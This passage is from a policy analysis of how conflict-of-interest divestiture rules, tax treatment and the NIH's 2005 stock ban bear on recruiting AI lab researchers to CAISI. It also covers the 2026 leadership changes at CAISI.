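The two sales were ten months apart, but a federal agency normally gives an employee at most 90 days to divest. A researcher who joined the government in November 2025 would have missed the first sale, in October, and waited nine months for the second. Anyone who had held shares for less than two years could not have sold them in the October sale.

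The tender offers are also rare evidence of how much stock employees sell when they are free to choose. OpenAI was prepared to let staff sell $10.3 billion of stock in October 2025, but they sold $6.6 billion. Staff reportedly read the shortfall as a sign of confidence. According to 金融界, Anthropic employees also sold less in early 2026 than the $5 billion to $6 billion that investors had reportedly wanted to buy, perhaps because some expected a better price after a listing. People who decline to sell at the market price evidently value their shares above it, so a forced sale would feel like a loss to them.

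But many employees did sell. Wilson (2026), in *AI liquidity*, estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic staff had cashed out $14 billion by June 2026. These sales don't show how many would accept full divestiture, since many people who sell part of a holding would presumably object to selling the rest. They do suggest that a substantial number want to sell some of their shares anyway, and the ethics rules cost them little on that part of their holdings.

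Outside the tender offers, sales were difficult. In May 2026 Anthropic acted against unofficial trading in its shares and warned that some offers from brokers and investment vehicles might be unauthorised. In a RealClearMarkets opinion piece on the move, *With Anthropic, Do Investors Own What They Think They Own?*, Ike Brannon of the Jack Kemp Foundation wrote that many employees wanted to cash in some shares and spread their risk. He wrote that the company had severely restricted such sales because they might lower the price in its next funding round. Before the listing, Forge told investors that Anthropic allowed no direct transfers of its shares.

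OpenAI's shares are hard to transfer too. Brian Nichols, who runs a group for small investors, wrote that the company did not allow direct transfers and that indirect stakes sold for about 3% above the price of the latest funding round. So there was no general discount on OpenAI shares. But the buyers were paying for stakes in funds and similar vehicles, and an employee who could not transfer her own shares could not get that price. For her, s is the wrong measure, because she has no permitted sale to discount. She is like the recruits whom Peña and colleagues described as unable, rather than unwilling, to divest.

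Anthropic's listing on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026 removed much of this difficulty for its staff, but only gradually. Lock-up agreements stop existing shareholders from selling for a time after a listing. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) set out the timetable:

- On the first trading day, current and former staff, along with directors and officers other than the founders, could sell up to 315 million shares between them.
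- Four more releases, between 15 December and 2 February, free about 1.3 billion shares held by various shareholders.
- A further 1.7 billion follow shortly after the company reports its 2026 results, with more after each later set of results until the restrictions end.

The agreements cover about 15.5 billion shares, including those that employees may receive from options and RSUs. Only about a tenth of that number could be sold by 2 February. If an agency ordered an official on the day of the listing to sell her shares, she would have until 17 February without a hardship extension, and might still hold shares she could not sell. By late 2027, both the problem and the discount should be mostly gone for Anthropic's former staff.

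OpenAI remains private. It filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, according to Forge's *OpenAI IPO*, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, later ruled out going public that year because the company had safety work to finish. Its finance chief told employees to expect a listing in 2027. A former OpenAI researcher and a former Anthropic researcher with equally valuable holdings would therefore face quite different obstacles in December 2026. The former Anthropic researcher can also use the small-holding exemptions for listed stock, though at $110 a share the $15,000 limit covers only 136 shares.

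Listing has another small benefit. Anthropic joined a large-cap stock index around the start of December, so an official who sells her shares and buys a diversified index fund may keep a little of her exposure to the company. This is far too little to replace a concentrated stake, but it slightly narrows the gap between g and r.

### What a certificate of divestiture saves

A researcher who has to sell shares at a large gain gets a large tax bill, but not all of it is a cost of joining the government, because she would normally owe tax on the gain whenever she sold. The forced sale makes her pay earlier, and a certificate of divestiture undoes that by postponing the tax.

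Suppose the researcher with $2 million of shares paid $200,000 for them. She sells at a 10% discount for $1.8 million, a gain of $1.6 million. The top federal rate on long-term capital gains is 23.8%, a 20% tax on the gain plus a 3.8% tax on investment income. The table excludes state taxes and assumes she sells everything at the end of her term.

| | Keeps her shares | Sells with a certificate | Sells without one |
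|---|---|---|---|
| Tax due on the forced sale | None | $0 | $380,800 |
| Investments at the end of the term | $3,000,000 | $1,980,000 | $1,561,120 |
| Tax on selling them then | $666,400 | $423,640 | $33,777 |
| Left after all tax | $2,333,600 | $1,556,360 | $1,527,343 |
| Cost compared with keeping the shares | None | $777,240 | $806,257 |

The certificate postpones $380,800 of tax but leaves her only about $29,000 better off. It works like an interest-free loan from the Treasury, because she earns a return on money she would otherwise have paid in tax and then repays it. The benefit grows the longer she leaves the money invested, and would be worth about $281,000 after ten years at 7% a year.

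The forced sale costs the researcher $1.02 million before tax but around $800,000 after tax, with or without the certificate, because the government would have taxed the growth she gave up. Most of the after-tax cost depends on her expectation that the shares will grow by 50%, and tax relief cannot compensate her for missing that growth.

For many lab employees, the certificate covers less than this example suggests, because it excludes ordinary income. With RSUs, the value of the shares on delivery is taxed as wages, and only later growth is a capital gain. If a company delivered shares worth $83 each at its listing and the employee sold them at $110, a certificate could postpone tax on only the $27 gain. The $83 would be taxed as pay even if she never joined the government, so the sale rule does not cause that tax.

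Selling shares from stock options without a certificate can cause a permanent loss. With some options, the whole gain counts as a capital gain if the employee keeps the shares for at least a year after buying them and two years after receiving the option. If an agency makes her sell sooner and she has no certificate, she generally pays ordinary income tax, at rates of up to 37%, on the gain she had already made when she used the option. If that applied to the whole $1.6 million gain, she would owe $592,000 instead of $380,800, a permanent cost of $211,200. If she has a certificate, section 421(d) of the Internal Revenue Code treats the sale as meeting both holding periods, so the gain remains a capital gain and she can postpone the tax on it. The certificate could therefore be worth far more to her than the $29,000 in the worked example. A special government employee who had to sell early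 would bear the full loss, because she cannot have a certificate.

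## What happened when the NIH made scientists sell stock?

The closest thing to a test of whether researchers would refuse a government job over having to sell stock comes from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency. In February 2005, the NIH's parent department told about 6,000 of the agency's about 17,500 staff that they could no longer own drug or biotech stock. After months of protest, the department replaced the ban in August with a milder limit that applied only to about 200 senior staff.

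### A scandal about consulting

The controversy began more over outside work than investments. Journalists and congressional investigators found that some NIH scientists had received lucrative consulting contracts, fees and stock options from drug and biotech companies (Pallarito, *Ethics rules may hurt NIH staffing*). A House committee raised the matter in December 2003, and the NIH director, Elias Zerhouni, proposed tighter rules in June 2004.

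Until then, ethics officials had judged consulting arrangements case by case. The Office of Government Ethics examined the NIH's ethics programme and concluded that this approach had not worked. Reviewers generally lacked the scientific expertise to tell whether a scientist's consulting overlapped with her official research. The office urged the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the NIH's parent department, to write special rules on consulting.

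HHS did so in its *Supplemental Standards of Ethical Conduct and Financial Disclosure Requirements for Employees* (2005), but it also limited stock ownership. Hooper and Pollner (2005), in *Special Reference Issue on the February 3, 2005, Conflict-of-Interest Rules*, an edition of a newsletter for NIH scientists, called these limits "perhaps the most unexpected part" of the package. HHS argued that the work of many NIH employees could affect whole industries, and that mergers and licensing deals made it hard for staff to know on any given day whether they had a conflict. A flat ban would also spare the ethics office from judging portfolios one by one.

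### The February rules

The interim rules took effect on 3 February 2005. The roughly 6,000 employees who had to file financial disclosure reports could own no stock in drug, biotech or medical-device companies. Other employees could hold up to $15,000 in each such company. Both limits included stock held by spouses and minor children. Diversified mutual funds were still allowed.

Staff normally had 90 days to sell, and HHS expected to allow up to 180 days for people with good cause, such as holding shares in a private company. Staff could also apply for certificates of divestiture.

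The same rules banned all NIH employees from consulting for drug and biotech companies. They also banned most paid work for hospitals, health insurers and universities that sought NIH grants, and restricted prizes worth more than $200.

The stock limits had an exception for equity earned as pay, so staff who came from industry could keep stock options and similar benefits from a former employer if they managed any conflicts. HHS called the exception "necessary to facilitate recruitment" of scientists who had started their careers in industry. To explain a parallel exception at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), it cited a 2004 National Academy of Sciences report that advised against making scientists give up such benefits when they entered public service.

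Suppose a chemist joined the NIH with $2 million of options from her old biotech employer. She could keep them under this exception, while a colleague who filed disclosure reports and had bought $20,000 of the same company's stock through a broker would have to sell. The government-wide rules on recusal and individual sale orders would still apply to her. But the blanket ban did not cover the kind of holding that AI lab researchers have, so the NIH's experience is mainly evidence about ordinary investments.

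### Protest and retreat

Zerhouni and other leaders presented the rules to staff at a meeting on 2 February. One lead researcher asked why a non-regulatory agency needed limits on investments. A branch chief could accept some of the requirements as a condition of hiring, but objected that "the rules are being changed midstream".

The Assembly of Scientists, a group of NIH researchers, complained that the ban covered nearly 40% of employees, including many with no authority over grants or research. A committee representing more than 3,000 fellows, who hold temporary training posts, warned that good applicants had other prestigious programmes to choose from. In March the NIH let 1,300 research fellows keep their stock, subject to individual review.

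HHS received more than 1,400 comments on the interim rules, about 1,200 of them from NIH employees. About 385 comments addressed the stock limits and about 365 addressed outside work, so the two drew similar amounts of criticism in early 2005.

Two senior scientists did more than complain about the stock rule. James Battey, director of the NIH's institute on deafness, said he would leave because of it, though he added that the decision was not "irrevocable". David Schwartz, a Duke University physician chosen in October 2004 to direct the environmental health institute, delayed taking the job. Zerhouni cited both cases at a Senate hearing in April as a reason for a more selective approach, according to KFF Health News' *NIH Director Zerhouni Says He Will Seek Changes in New Conflict-of-Interest Rules*. He told senators that the stock rule would have a "deleterious impact" and that its philosophy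 suited a regulatory agency better than a scientific one.

Schwartz is the clearest case of a recruit whom the rules held back, though it took little to win him over. He accepted the job in mid-May, three and a half months after Zerhouni announced the rules and before HHS had changed them. California Healthline's *NIH Official To Accept Position* reported that talks with Zerhouni about revising the stock rule had persuaded him. Schwartz also promised to keep no more than $15,000 of stock in listed biomedical companies and to hand it to an outside manager. He was evidently willing to sell a good deal of stock, so he objected more to a total ban, or to the uncertainty around it, than to selling.

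Staff originally had until early July 2005 to sell. NIH officials extended the deadline to 3 October, and NIH's *Questions and Answers for Employees* later gave it as 2 January 2006. HHS replaced the ban on 31 August 2005, before either extended deadline, so no filer ever reached a fixed date on which they had to choose between selling everything and leaving. Some people may have sold early, although ethics officials had strongly urged them to wait.

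### Who had to sell in the end

In HHS's final version of the *Supplemental Standards* (2005), the stock limits applied only to senior employees, their spouses and their minor children. The department defined senior employees as:

- the NIH director and deputy director, and senior staff in the director's office who reported directly to the director;
- the directors, deputy directors, scientific directors and clinical directors of each institute and centre;
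- officials running outside grant programmes who reported directly to the head of an institute or centre;
- anyone else whom ethics officials or the NIH director designated as having equivalent authority.

There were about 200 of these people, according to MDedge, a medical news site. Each family could hold up to $15,000 in any one affected company and $50,000 in funds that specialised in such companies. Together, these holdings had to make up less than half of the family's investments. If a holding grew past $15,000, the employee had to sell the excess.

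| | February 2005 rules | August 2005 rules |
|---|---|---|
| No drug or biotech stock allowed | About 6,000 filers | Nobody |
| Up to $15,000 allowed in each company | All other staff | About 200 senior staff |
| No fixed limit, but a sale possible after individual review | 1,300 fellows, from March | All other staff |
| Equity earned as pay in an earlier industry job | Allowed if conflicts were managed | Allowed if conflicts were managed |
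| Consulting for drug and biotech companies | Banned for all staff | Banned for all staff |
| Last day to sell | Early July 2005, later 2 January 2006 | 30 January 2006 |

HHS changed the February ban partly because most commenters wanted narrower limits, and partly because the NIH had put more staff and training into handling conflicts one at a time. The department did not concede that the ban had been unreasonable, and noted that FDA employees had faced similar limits since 1972. It also said that many commenters had misunderstood what they were asking for, since under the government-wide rules an ethics official could still order an individual to sell.

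### What staff said in 2006

HHS had promised to check whether the rules harmed hiring and retention. The NIH hired a research firm, ORC Macro, which surveyed all current employees online in the summer of 2006. About 8,000 (48%) replied. The NIH published the results that October (NIH 2006).

| Group | Result |
|---|---|
| All respondents | 56% expected the rules to harm recruitment |
| Scientists | 74.9% expected the rules to harm recruitment |
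| Tenured and tenure-track scientists | 90.9% expected the rules to harm recruitment |
| Scientists | 18.1% had looked for another job, or considered it, because of the rules |
| Tenured and tenure-track scientists | 38.9% had looked for another job, or considered it, because of the rules |
| All respondents | 7.2% had sold holdings |

More than half of respondents expected the rules to harm recruitment, but at most 14% thought their own career outlook had suffered, since 67% reported no effect and 19% a positive one. Staff may have assumed that potential recruits would react more strongly than they had themselves, or they may have known of candidates who had turned the NIH down. The survey covered only people who already worked there, so it cannot show which explanation is right.

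The job-hunting figures also overstate how many people were looking for work elsewhere, because the question combined those who were sending out applications with those who had only thought about it. Outsourcing-Pharma's *NIH employees express dissatisfaction with new rules* (2006) reports that in the same survey, nearly 90% of researchers said they intended to be at the NIH a year later, and 81% of scientists were satisfied with their jobs. These results are consistent with scientists being annoyed enough to consider leaving but not enough to go.

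The survey also cannot isolate the effect of selling stock. By the summer of 2006, the fixed stock limits covered about 200 people, while the ban on consulting for industry covered everyone, so much of the scientists' discontent that summer was probably about consulting. Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist at the NIH and a leader of the Assembly of Scientists, singled out the "absolute ban" on consulting when he told Pallarito that the rules went far beyond preventing conflicts.

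The 7.2% who had sold holdings come to roughly 580 people, nearly three times the number under the fixed limits. Some may have sold in early 2005, when they expected the strict ban to take effect, and others after an ethics official reviewed their case. All of them still worked at the NIH when they answered, so several hundred people were willing to sell at least some stock and stay. The survey did not include anyone who had resigned instead.

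About 73% of respondents thought the rules would improve the agency's credibility with the public. Presumably, many of them also expected the rules to hurt recruitment.

### Did anyone actually leave?

In NIH's *Memorandum on Ethics Survey Results*, Zerhouni compared the survey with personnel records, which showed no change in the rate at which NIH scientists resigned or retired between the previous several years and 2005. He acknowledged the concerns about recruitment and retention but did not plan to revise the rules. His deputy, Raynard Kington, said the NIH would be the first to ask for changes if it found objective evidence of harm, "but we're not there yet".

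The records are the best evidence on departures because they count people who actually left. They are strong evidence against the idea that 38.9% of tenured and tenure-track scientists were about to leave. But they cover only 2005, and scientists with laboratories and grants can take more than a year to move. The strict stock ban also never reached its deadline, so the records don't show how many people would have resigned if HHS had enforced it.

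An overall rate can also hide a small number of important losses. Suppose an agency has 2,000 scientists and normally loses 100 a year. Chance would often move that figure by about ten in either direction, so nobody could detect five extra resignations over ethics rules from the total. If those five ran major programmes, the agency would still have a serious problem.

The NIH believed it had lost such people. Its *Evaluation of the Impact of the New Conflicts of Interest Regulations*, a request for permission to run more surveys, states that some senior directors and scientists had left to avoid complying, and that others who had planned to join had withdrawn or delayed. The request gives no names or numbers, and the NIH wrote it to convince budget officials that the surveys were necessary. Still, the NIH was well placed to know of individual cases, and a few departures among senior staff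 are compatible with a flat resignation rate.

### Three years later

Between October 2008 and January 2009, researchers mailed a survey to 900 NIH research faculty, and 70.1% replied. Of those who replied, 80% still considered the rules too restrictive and 77% thought they hindered the agency's mission. Only 45% believed the rules had improved public trust.

The rules had changed what scientists did outside the NIH. The share who reported any relationship with industry fell from 51.8% to 33.2%. The share who consulted fell from 33.1% to 7.8%, and the share who served on companies' scientific advisory boards fell from 31.5% to 16.0%.

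The scientists who stayed strongly disliked the rules but published about as much as before. Respondents averaged 5.29 articles a year between 2002 and 2005 and 5.26 between 2005 and 2008, a difference that chance could easily explain. Article counts don't measure quality, however, and the survey reached only scientists who had put up with the rules for three years. Like the 2006 survey, it missed those who had left or never applied.

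### The surveys that could have settled it

The NIH had designed two further surveys to fill that gap. Interviewers would telephone 400 potential applicants and ask whether the rules had affected, or would affect, their willingness to take a job there. A postal survey of 100 senior scientists and administrators who had left voluntarily since February 2005 would cover what part the rules had played in their decision to leave. The design, fieldwork and analysis would cost $93,259, and the final report was due 15 weeks after the White House budget office gave its approval.

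In October 2006 the survey of former staff was still waiting for that approval, according to NIH's *IC Directors' Meeting Highlights*. No results from either survey appear to have been published, and Peña and colleagues found none in their 2014 review.

Even the applicant survey would have been an imperfect guide to recruitment from industry. The NIH planned to draw names from a database of grant applicants and advisers, and expected most of them to work at universities or research institutes. Few would have resembled a scientist leaving a biotech start-up with stock options, the closest match to a researcher leaving an AI lab. An AI institute could get a better answer by asking the same questions of current AI lab employees and of candidates who had turned it down.

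### How much carries over to AI researchers

Most NIH staff probably lost little by selling. Shares in large drug companies trade on exchanges, so their owners could sell at the market price and buy a diversified fund. AI researchers may have far more at stake, and those with private shares may be unable to sell at all. The NIH's steady resignation rate therefore does not show that AI researchers would accept having to sell lab equity worth millions.

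The reaction was strong even though the financial cost was small. People who could have sold at a fair price called the rules ruinous, and two senior scientists put their jobs or appointments in doubt. Part of the resistance was about fairness. Speakers at the staff meeting objected to limits on spouses' investments and to restrictions that outside advisers to the NIH did not face. A calculation of lost returns leaves out such motives, so it may underestimate how many people a sale requirement deters.

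The NIH changed the rules for people who already worked there, while an AI institute presents its rules to people before they join. Recruits who know the rules in advance have less reason to feel cheated, as the branch chief's remark about conditions of hiring suggests. But they can also avoid the rules more easily, by staying in their current jobs, whereas an NIH scientist had to find another job and perhaps move a laboratory. Resignations at the NIH therefore probably understate how many outsiders the same rules would discourage.

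The August compromise would also help AI evaluators less than it helped most NIH scientists. HHS could lift the fixed limits for junior staff because few of them made decisions for the whole agency, and it left the remaining conflicts to individual review. But even a junior CAISI researcher has a conflict if she owns equity in a lab whose models she tests. An individual review could still require her to sell, even if the rules exempted equity earned as pay from any automatic ban.

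Finally, the NIH was large enough to absorb a few refusals, but a small institute might not be. Senior recruits can also bring a team. Schwartz brought 23 colleagues from Duke, so the NIH could have lost 24 people if the stock rule had kept him away.

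## Have ethics rules deterred other candidates for office?

Ethics rules have led some wealthy people to give up senior posts in the US government, but no reliable count exists. In surveys from around 2000, appointees and potential appointees complained more about slow procedures, paperwork and pay than about having to sell investments. Business executives worried more about conflict-of-interest rules than academics did, and AI researchers with large holdings are more like the executives than the academics in this respect.

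The Congressional Research Service's *Entering the Executive Branch of Government* describes the American approach as the "three-D" method of disclosure, disqualification (recusal) and divestiture. Disclosure takes time and reduces an official's privacy, while divestiture can cost her money. Complaints about ethics rules often conflate the two, though someone can struggle with disclosure forms for weeks without having to sell any shares.

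### Paperwork and delay

*The Merit and Reputation of an Administration* (Light and Thomas, 2000) reports a telephone survey of 435 people who held Senate-confirmed posts between 1984 and 1999. Light and Thomas conducted it for the Presidential Appointee Initiative, a Brookings Institution project, and compared the answers with those from a 1985 survey of 532 earlier appointees.

| Complaint | Appointees of 1964–84 | Appointees of 1984–99 |
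|---|---|---|
| Senate confirmation took too long | 24% | 39% |
| Disclosure and other forms took too long | 13% | 34% |
| Conflict-of-interest review took too long | 6% | 17% |
| Information for the disclosure forms was difficult to collect | 17% | 32% |
| Disclosure and conflict rules were unreasonable or went too far | 42% | 37% |

Appointees found the paperwork much harder than their predecessors had, but they objected slightly less to the rules themselves. One official from the first Bush administration had few investments but called the financial review "excruciating" because it required explaining some unusual stock options to one reviewer after another.

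The interviewers did not ask whether anyone had lost money on a forced sale. Going by the wording of the salary question, 46% of appointees had earned more before taking office, though the main text of the report treats the same figures as pay rises. The interviewers also asked about later careers, and 36% thought their service had raised their earning power, while 8% thought it had lowered it. People who expect to earn more after leaving office can more easily accept a loss when they enter it.

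All 435 of Light and Thomas's respondents had taken the job, so if every candidate with a large private shareholding had refused, they would have found nobody with a large loss to report. Only 18% of respondents came directly from a business, while 35% already worked for the federal government and had probably dealt with its ethics rules before.

An appendix on presidential appointments from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, shows how appointees who served between June 1979 and December 1984 complied with ethics rules. About 32% sold stock or other assets in order to serve, 17% signed a recusal statement and 33% did not have to do anything. The figures don't show how much those who sold assets gave up, or whether they got a fair price.

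Some defenders of the rules think critics blame the wrong part of the process. Scott Harshbarger, president of Common Cause, told a Senate committee in 2001 that politicised appointments and media scandals were a bigger problem than financial disclosure laws. Common Cause campaigns for strong ethics rules, so it had an interest in this conclusion, but the survey also found more complaints about the Senate than about conflict reviews.

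### What potential appointees expected to lose

People who have never held office are a better group to ask about deterrence. *Posts of Honor* (Light and Thomas 2001) reports interviews with 580 leaders from six fields, none of whom had ever been a presidential appointee. The interviewers explained that conflict-of-interest laws might require appointees to sell certain holdings and might restrict their work after leaving. They then asked the leaders to rate how large the personal financial impact would be, from 1 (none) to 5 (a great deal).

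In the table, answers of 4 or 5 count as a large impact. The other columns show how many people thought each change would make an appointment more attractive.

| Group | Expected a large financial impact | Attracted by easier conflict rules | Attracted by better pay | Attracted by a simpler process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fortune 500 executives | 25% | 53% | 57% | 80% |
| Lobbyists | 36% | 62% | 77% | 79% |
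| University presidents | 13% | 30% | 69% | 74% |
| Think tank scholars | 7% | 30% | 72% | 78% |
| Nonprofit chief executives | 5% | 18% | 75% | 72% |
| State and local officials | 5% | 20% | 74% | 58% |

Across all six groups, 36% said that easier conflict rules would make a post more attractive, compared with 71% for better pay and 73% for a simpler process. Responses differed widely between groups. Among executives, easier conflict rules were almost as popular as better pay, and the gap was within the margin of error of about ten percentage points. Executives were also about five times as likely as state and local officials to expect a large financial impact, though 41% of executives expected little or none.

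The question combined forced sales with limits on later work, so the answers don't show which of them worried people. Lobbyists probably had the limits on later work in mind, since they earn their living by contacting officials. Executives were more likely thinking of their shares, but Light and Thomas did not ask them which mattered. The sample of executives may also be unrepresentative: of the 927 eligible, 100 gave interviews, 330 refused, and the interviewers filled their quota before reaching the rest.

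About a fifth of the 580 leaders had once been considered for an appointment. Of these, 47% had declined it or said that they would have. The report quotes twelve of their explanations, which include bad timing, young children, a lower salary, the cost of living in Washington and an invasive process. None mentions selling assets. However, these twelve are only a selection, and some came from people who had never received an offer and so may not have learned what they would have to sell.

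A statistical analysis of the same survey found that three beliefs best predicted a favourable view of service: that it was an honour, that it offered a chance to make a difference, and that the appointment process was fair. Views on salary and fears of losing promotions mattered much less. But the interviewers had asked people to imagine serving a president they admired, and people are likely to give money more weight when a real job requires them to sell most of what they own.

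### Scientists from industry

The National Academies have worried about recruiting scientists to senior government posts since at least 1992. In the preface to that year's report, the panel's chairman acknowledged that there was "little statistical data on the problem" and that the study drew mainly on the panel members' own judgement. A paper based on the study, in the National Academies' *National Issues in Science and Technology 1993*, argued that conflict-of-interest laws, "especially those governing postgovernment employment", deterred public-minded scientists and engineers. The panel's main complaint about ethics rules was about these employment restrictions rather than forced sales.

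A later panel of eleven former senior officials gave more attention to shares. According to the National Academies appendix, private stock and unvested options are difficult to sell, and an early sale of a small technology company's stock may bring in little because much of its value depends on growth that comes only after years of investment in research. A blind trust doesn't help, because the official must sell her existing investments before setting one up.

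In *Science and Technology in the National Interest* (2001), the National Academies panel also tried to measure deterrence. Since nobody kept records of people who declined nominations, the panel compared where science and technology appointees had come from in the second year of three presidencies. Industry supplied 19 of 71 under Reagan and 18 of 78 under the first President Bush, or about 25% overall. Under Clinton it supplied 9 of 73, or 12%.

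A fall of this size is unlikely to be due to chance, but the panel had little basis for its explanation. Citing its members' experience, it blamed restrictions before and after government service rather than differences between the parties. The fall coincided with a change of party, and a Democratic president may have chosen fewer people from business. Section 208 applied under all three presidents. Clinton tightened the rules on his first day in office by extending the ban on senior appointees lobbying their former agencies from one year to five. If the rules did cause the fall, limits on later work are at least as likely to be responsible as forced sales.

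The argument also rests on a difference of about nine people. Industry supplied 9 appointees under Clinton and would have supplied about 18 if it had kept its 25% share. The National Academies' *Preemployment Requirements and Postemployment Restrictions*, an appendix to a 2005 report, repeats the points about private stock and options in nearly the same words, without new figures. It therefore adds little evidence, although it shows that people were still making the complaint.

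### Defence nominees who had to sell

Some of the strictest sale requirements have applied to senior posts at the Defense Department. The Senate Armed Services Committee, which reviews nominees for these posts, barred them from owning stocks or bonds in any of the more than 48,000 companies with Defense Department contracts, according to Federal News Network's *DoD conflict of interest rule does not apply to senators* (2010). The rule also covered the committee's staff but not its senators.

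This goes much further than section 208, which requires only recusal. For example, according to the National Academies, the department's director of research and engineering typically had to sell holdings even in power companies that supplied military bases. Under a rule like this, a nominee with shares in an AI lab that sold its models to the Defense Department would have to give up those shares, even if her job had nothing to do with AI.

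Some nominees accept divestiture terms. John Rood, an executive at the defence company Lockheed Martin, told senators in November 2017 that his ethics agreement required him to divest, Breaking Defense (2017) reported. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved him two weeks later, according to Defense Daily's *SASC OKs Lockheed Executive For DoD Policy Post*. Lockheed's shares trade on an exchange, so he could sell any he owned at the market price.

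In the clearest cases of people giving up a government post because of their holdings, two of President Trump's choices to lead branches of the armed forces withdrew in February 2017. Philip Bilden, his pick for the Navy, said that he could not satisfy the Office of Government Ethics without "materially adverse divestment of my family's private financial interests", according to Ynet's *Trump's pick for US Navy secretary withdraws* (2017). Vincent Viola, his pick for the Army, found it impossible to separate himself from businesses he had built over 35 years, Fox News reported. Neither man blamed the committee's rule on contractors in his statement, so their cases do not show what that rule added to the ordinary ethics requirements.

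No published tally shows how many defence nominees have withdrawn because of the rule, and counts of all withdrawals are a poor substitute. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Nominees Withdraw at Record Rate as Rare GOP Dissent Grows* (2025) found that the White House had withdrawn more than 50 nominees that year, the most in any single year for decades. Nominees gave reasons such as health and personal considerations, which could include money, and a growing number lacked the votes for confirmation. Senate records also omit candidates who drop out before the president submits their names.

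### From politicians and executives to AI researchers

Academic research on how ethics laws affect who seeks office has often concerned elected politicians. Rosenson's 2006 study examined US state ethics laws and who becomes a legislator, while Fisman, Schulz and Vig studied asset disclosure by politicians in India. Disclosure may deter candidates who value their privacy or have something to hide, but it doesn't require them to sell anything. Even a large effect of disclosure on who runs for office would therefore not show how many engineers would refuse to sell their shares. An engineer considering a job at CAISI also doesn't have to win an election, and usually has a well-paid job that she can keep.

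None of the surveys or reports separates the effect of forced sales from the effects of disclosure or limits on work after leaving government. The defence rule covers companies that a nominee's job may never affect, so researchers might have been able to use it to compare similar nominees, only some of whom had to sell. But they would need to know who had turned down a post and what those people owned.

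The answers from Fortune 500 executives are probably a better guide to how AI researchers would react than the averages are. A researcher with several million dollars in one company has more at stake than most university presidents or state officials. If the company is private, she may also find her shares harder to sell than an executive of a listed company would. The NIH scientists are a weaker guide here because most of them had ordinary investments.

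The withdrawals of Bilden and Viola show that some people with large private interests will refuse to sell. But Viola would have had to give up businesses he had built himself. A lab employee who leaves for government gives up her role at the company whether or not she sells her shares. By selling, she loses any future growth in their value, but not control of a business. Viola's case may therefore overstate how strongly researchers would resist.

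Stock options have long been a problem for both groups. Around 2000, the Office of Government Ethics explored changing the tax code so that certificates of divestiture would cover the sale of many stock options, but the certificates still cover only capital gains.

The National Academies observed that lawyers and economists can often advance their careers by spending time in government, but that scientists may have to interrupt their research and fall behind in a fast-moving field. Someone who left an AI lab for two years would face that risk even if she owned no equity. Researchers who compare recruits from industry with those from elsewhere could easily mistake its effect on recruitment for an effect of the ethics rules.

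## What limits recruitment at AI safety institutes?

In 2026, money and politics limited recruitment at CAISI more visibly than divestiture rules did. The office had about $15 million to spend, and none of its six teams was hiring at the end of September. The only director it recruited from a leading AI lab lost the job within days, after he had reportedly given up his shares. No candidate is publicly known to have turned CAISI down over having to sell shares, although someone who did would have little reason to announce it.

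### The Collin Burns case

In April 2026, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had been a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead CAISI. He reportedly gave up Anthropic equity to take the post, about seven months before the company's stock-market listing. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the White House removed him after four days, partly because the administration disliked Anthropic. By then, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a supply-chain risk because of the dispute over military use of its models.

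The Commerce Department gave a different account. In *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), a department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to go in a different direction. Unnamed sources cited in the article said Burns was still going through onboarding when the department picked Chris Fall instead.

The accounts differ on whether Burns had started and on who made the decision. The Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) suggests that he had started, since it describes a director "hired and then fired within days". The difference on the first point may be small, because a new employee can easily still be filling in forms on the fourth day. The official gave no reason for the change, so the department's account does not rule out that Burns lost the job because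 of his ties to Anthropic.

It is also unclear whether Burns had to sell. The post does not need Senate confirmation, so no committee could have made selling a condition of approval. The requirement could only have come from a department finding that his shares created a substantial conflict, or from an agency-wide rule. Neither Transformer nor Mitchell mentions such a finding or rule. Burns may have acted on advice from ethics officials, or expected them to ask him to sell.

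A finding would have been likely if he had kept the shares, since he could hardly have run CAISI while staying out of every matter affecting Anthropic. The small-holding exemptions could not have helped him, because Anthropic was still private in April. In practice, he probably had to choose between the shares and the job.

"Gave up" could also mean that Burns sold vested shares, probably because of the ethics rules, or that he lost unvested equity simply by resigning. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the sacrifice was due to the rules without knowing how much of his equity had vested.

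The case is still the best single piece of evidence on how a lab researcher responds to the choice between keeping a financial interest and taking a government job. Burns took the job. His appointment apparently ended because he had worked at Anthropic. A researcher can sell a financial interest in the company in an afternoon if there is a buyer, but selling it doesn't change her employment history.

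Other lab researchers will have noticed what happened to him. A forced sale costs more per month of service if the job ends early. For the researcher whose sale cost her an expected $1.02 million over a two-year term, the cost was $42,500 per month in office. If she lost the post after three months and could not buy the shares back, it would be $340,000 per month. Anthropic's listing has eased this problem for its former staff, who can now buy shares on the open market if a government job falls through, though perhaps at a higher price and after paying tax. Former OpenAI staff cannot do the same while their company remains private. Political risk and divestiture therefore make each other worse, which separate survey questions about each would not show.

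### CAISI's leadership since April 2026

Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration, led CAISI for three months. The Commerce Department confirmed his resignation on 20 July. *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned* (Collins, 2026) noted that nobody had given a reason. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary (*Scoop: Trump AI security agency head resigns*, 2026). Arvind Raman became acting director, three weeks after he was sworn in as head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI.

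The department told Axios that it expected to announce a new director within weeks, and that Raman had already been reviewing candidates. On 8 November, sixteen weeks later, CAISI still had no permanent director. The more obvious explanation is that the administration had not settled who should control the office, though candidates may have refused the job rather than sell their shares.

In October the White House planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to co-manage CAISI six months earlier, and a White House official complained of poor coordination with the Commerce Department.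 Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November CAISI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

By the end of September the office had changed its name to CAISSI, but NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still lists testing, voluntary standards and agreements with developers as the office's main work.

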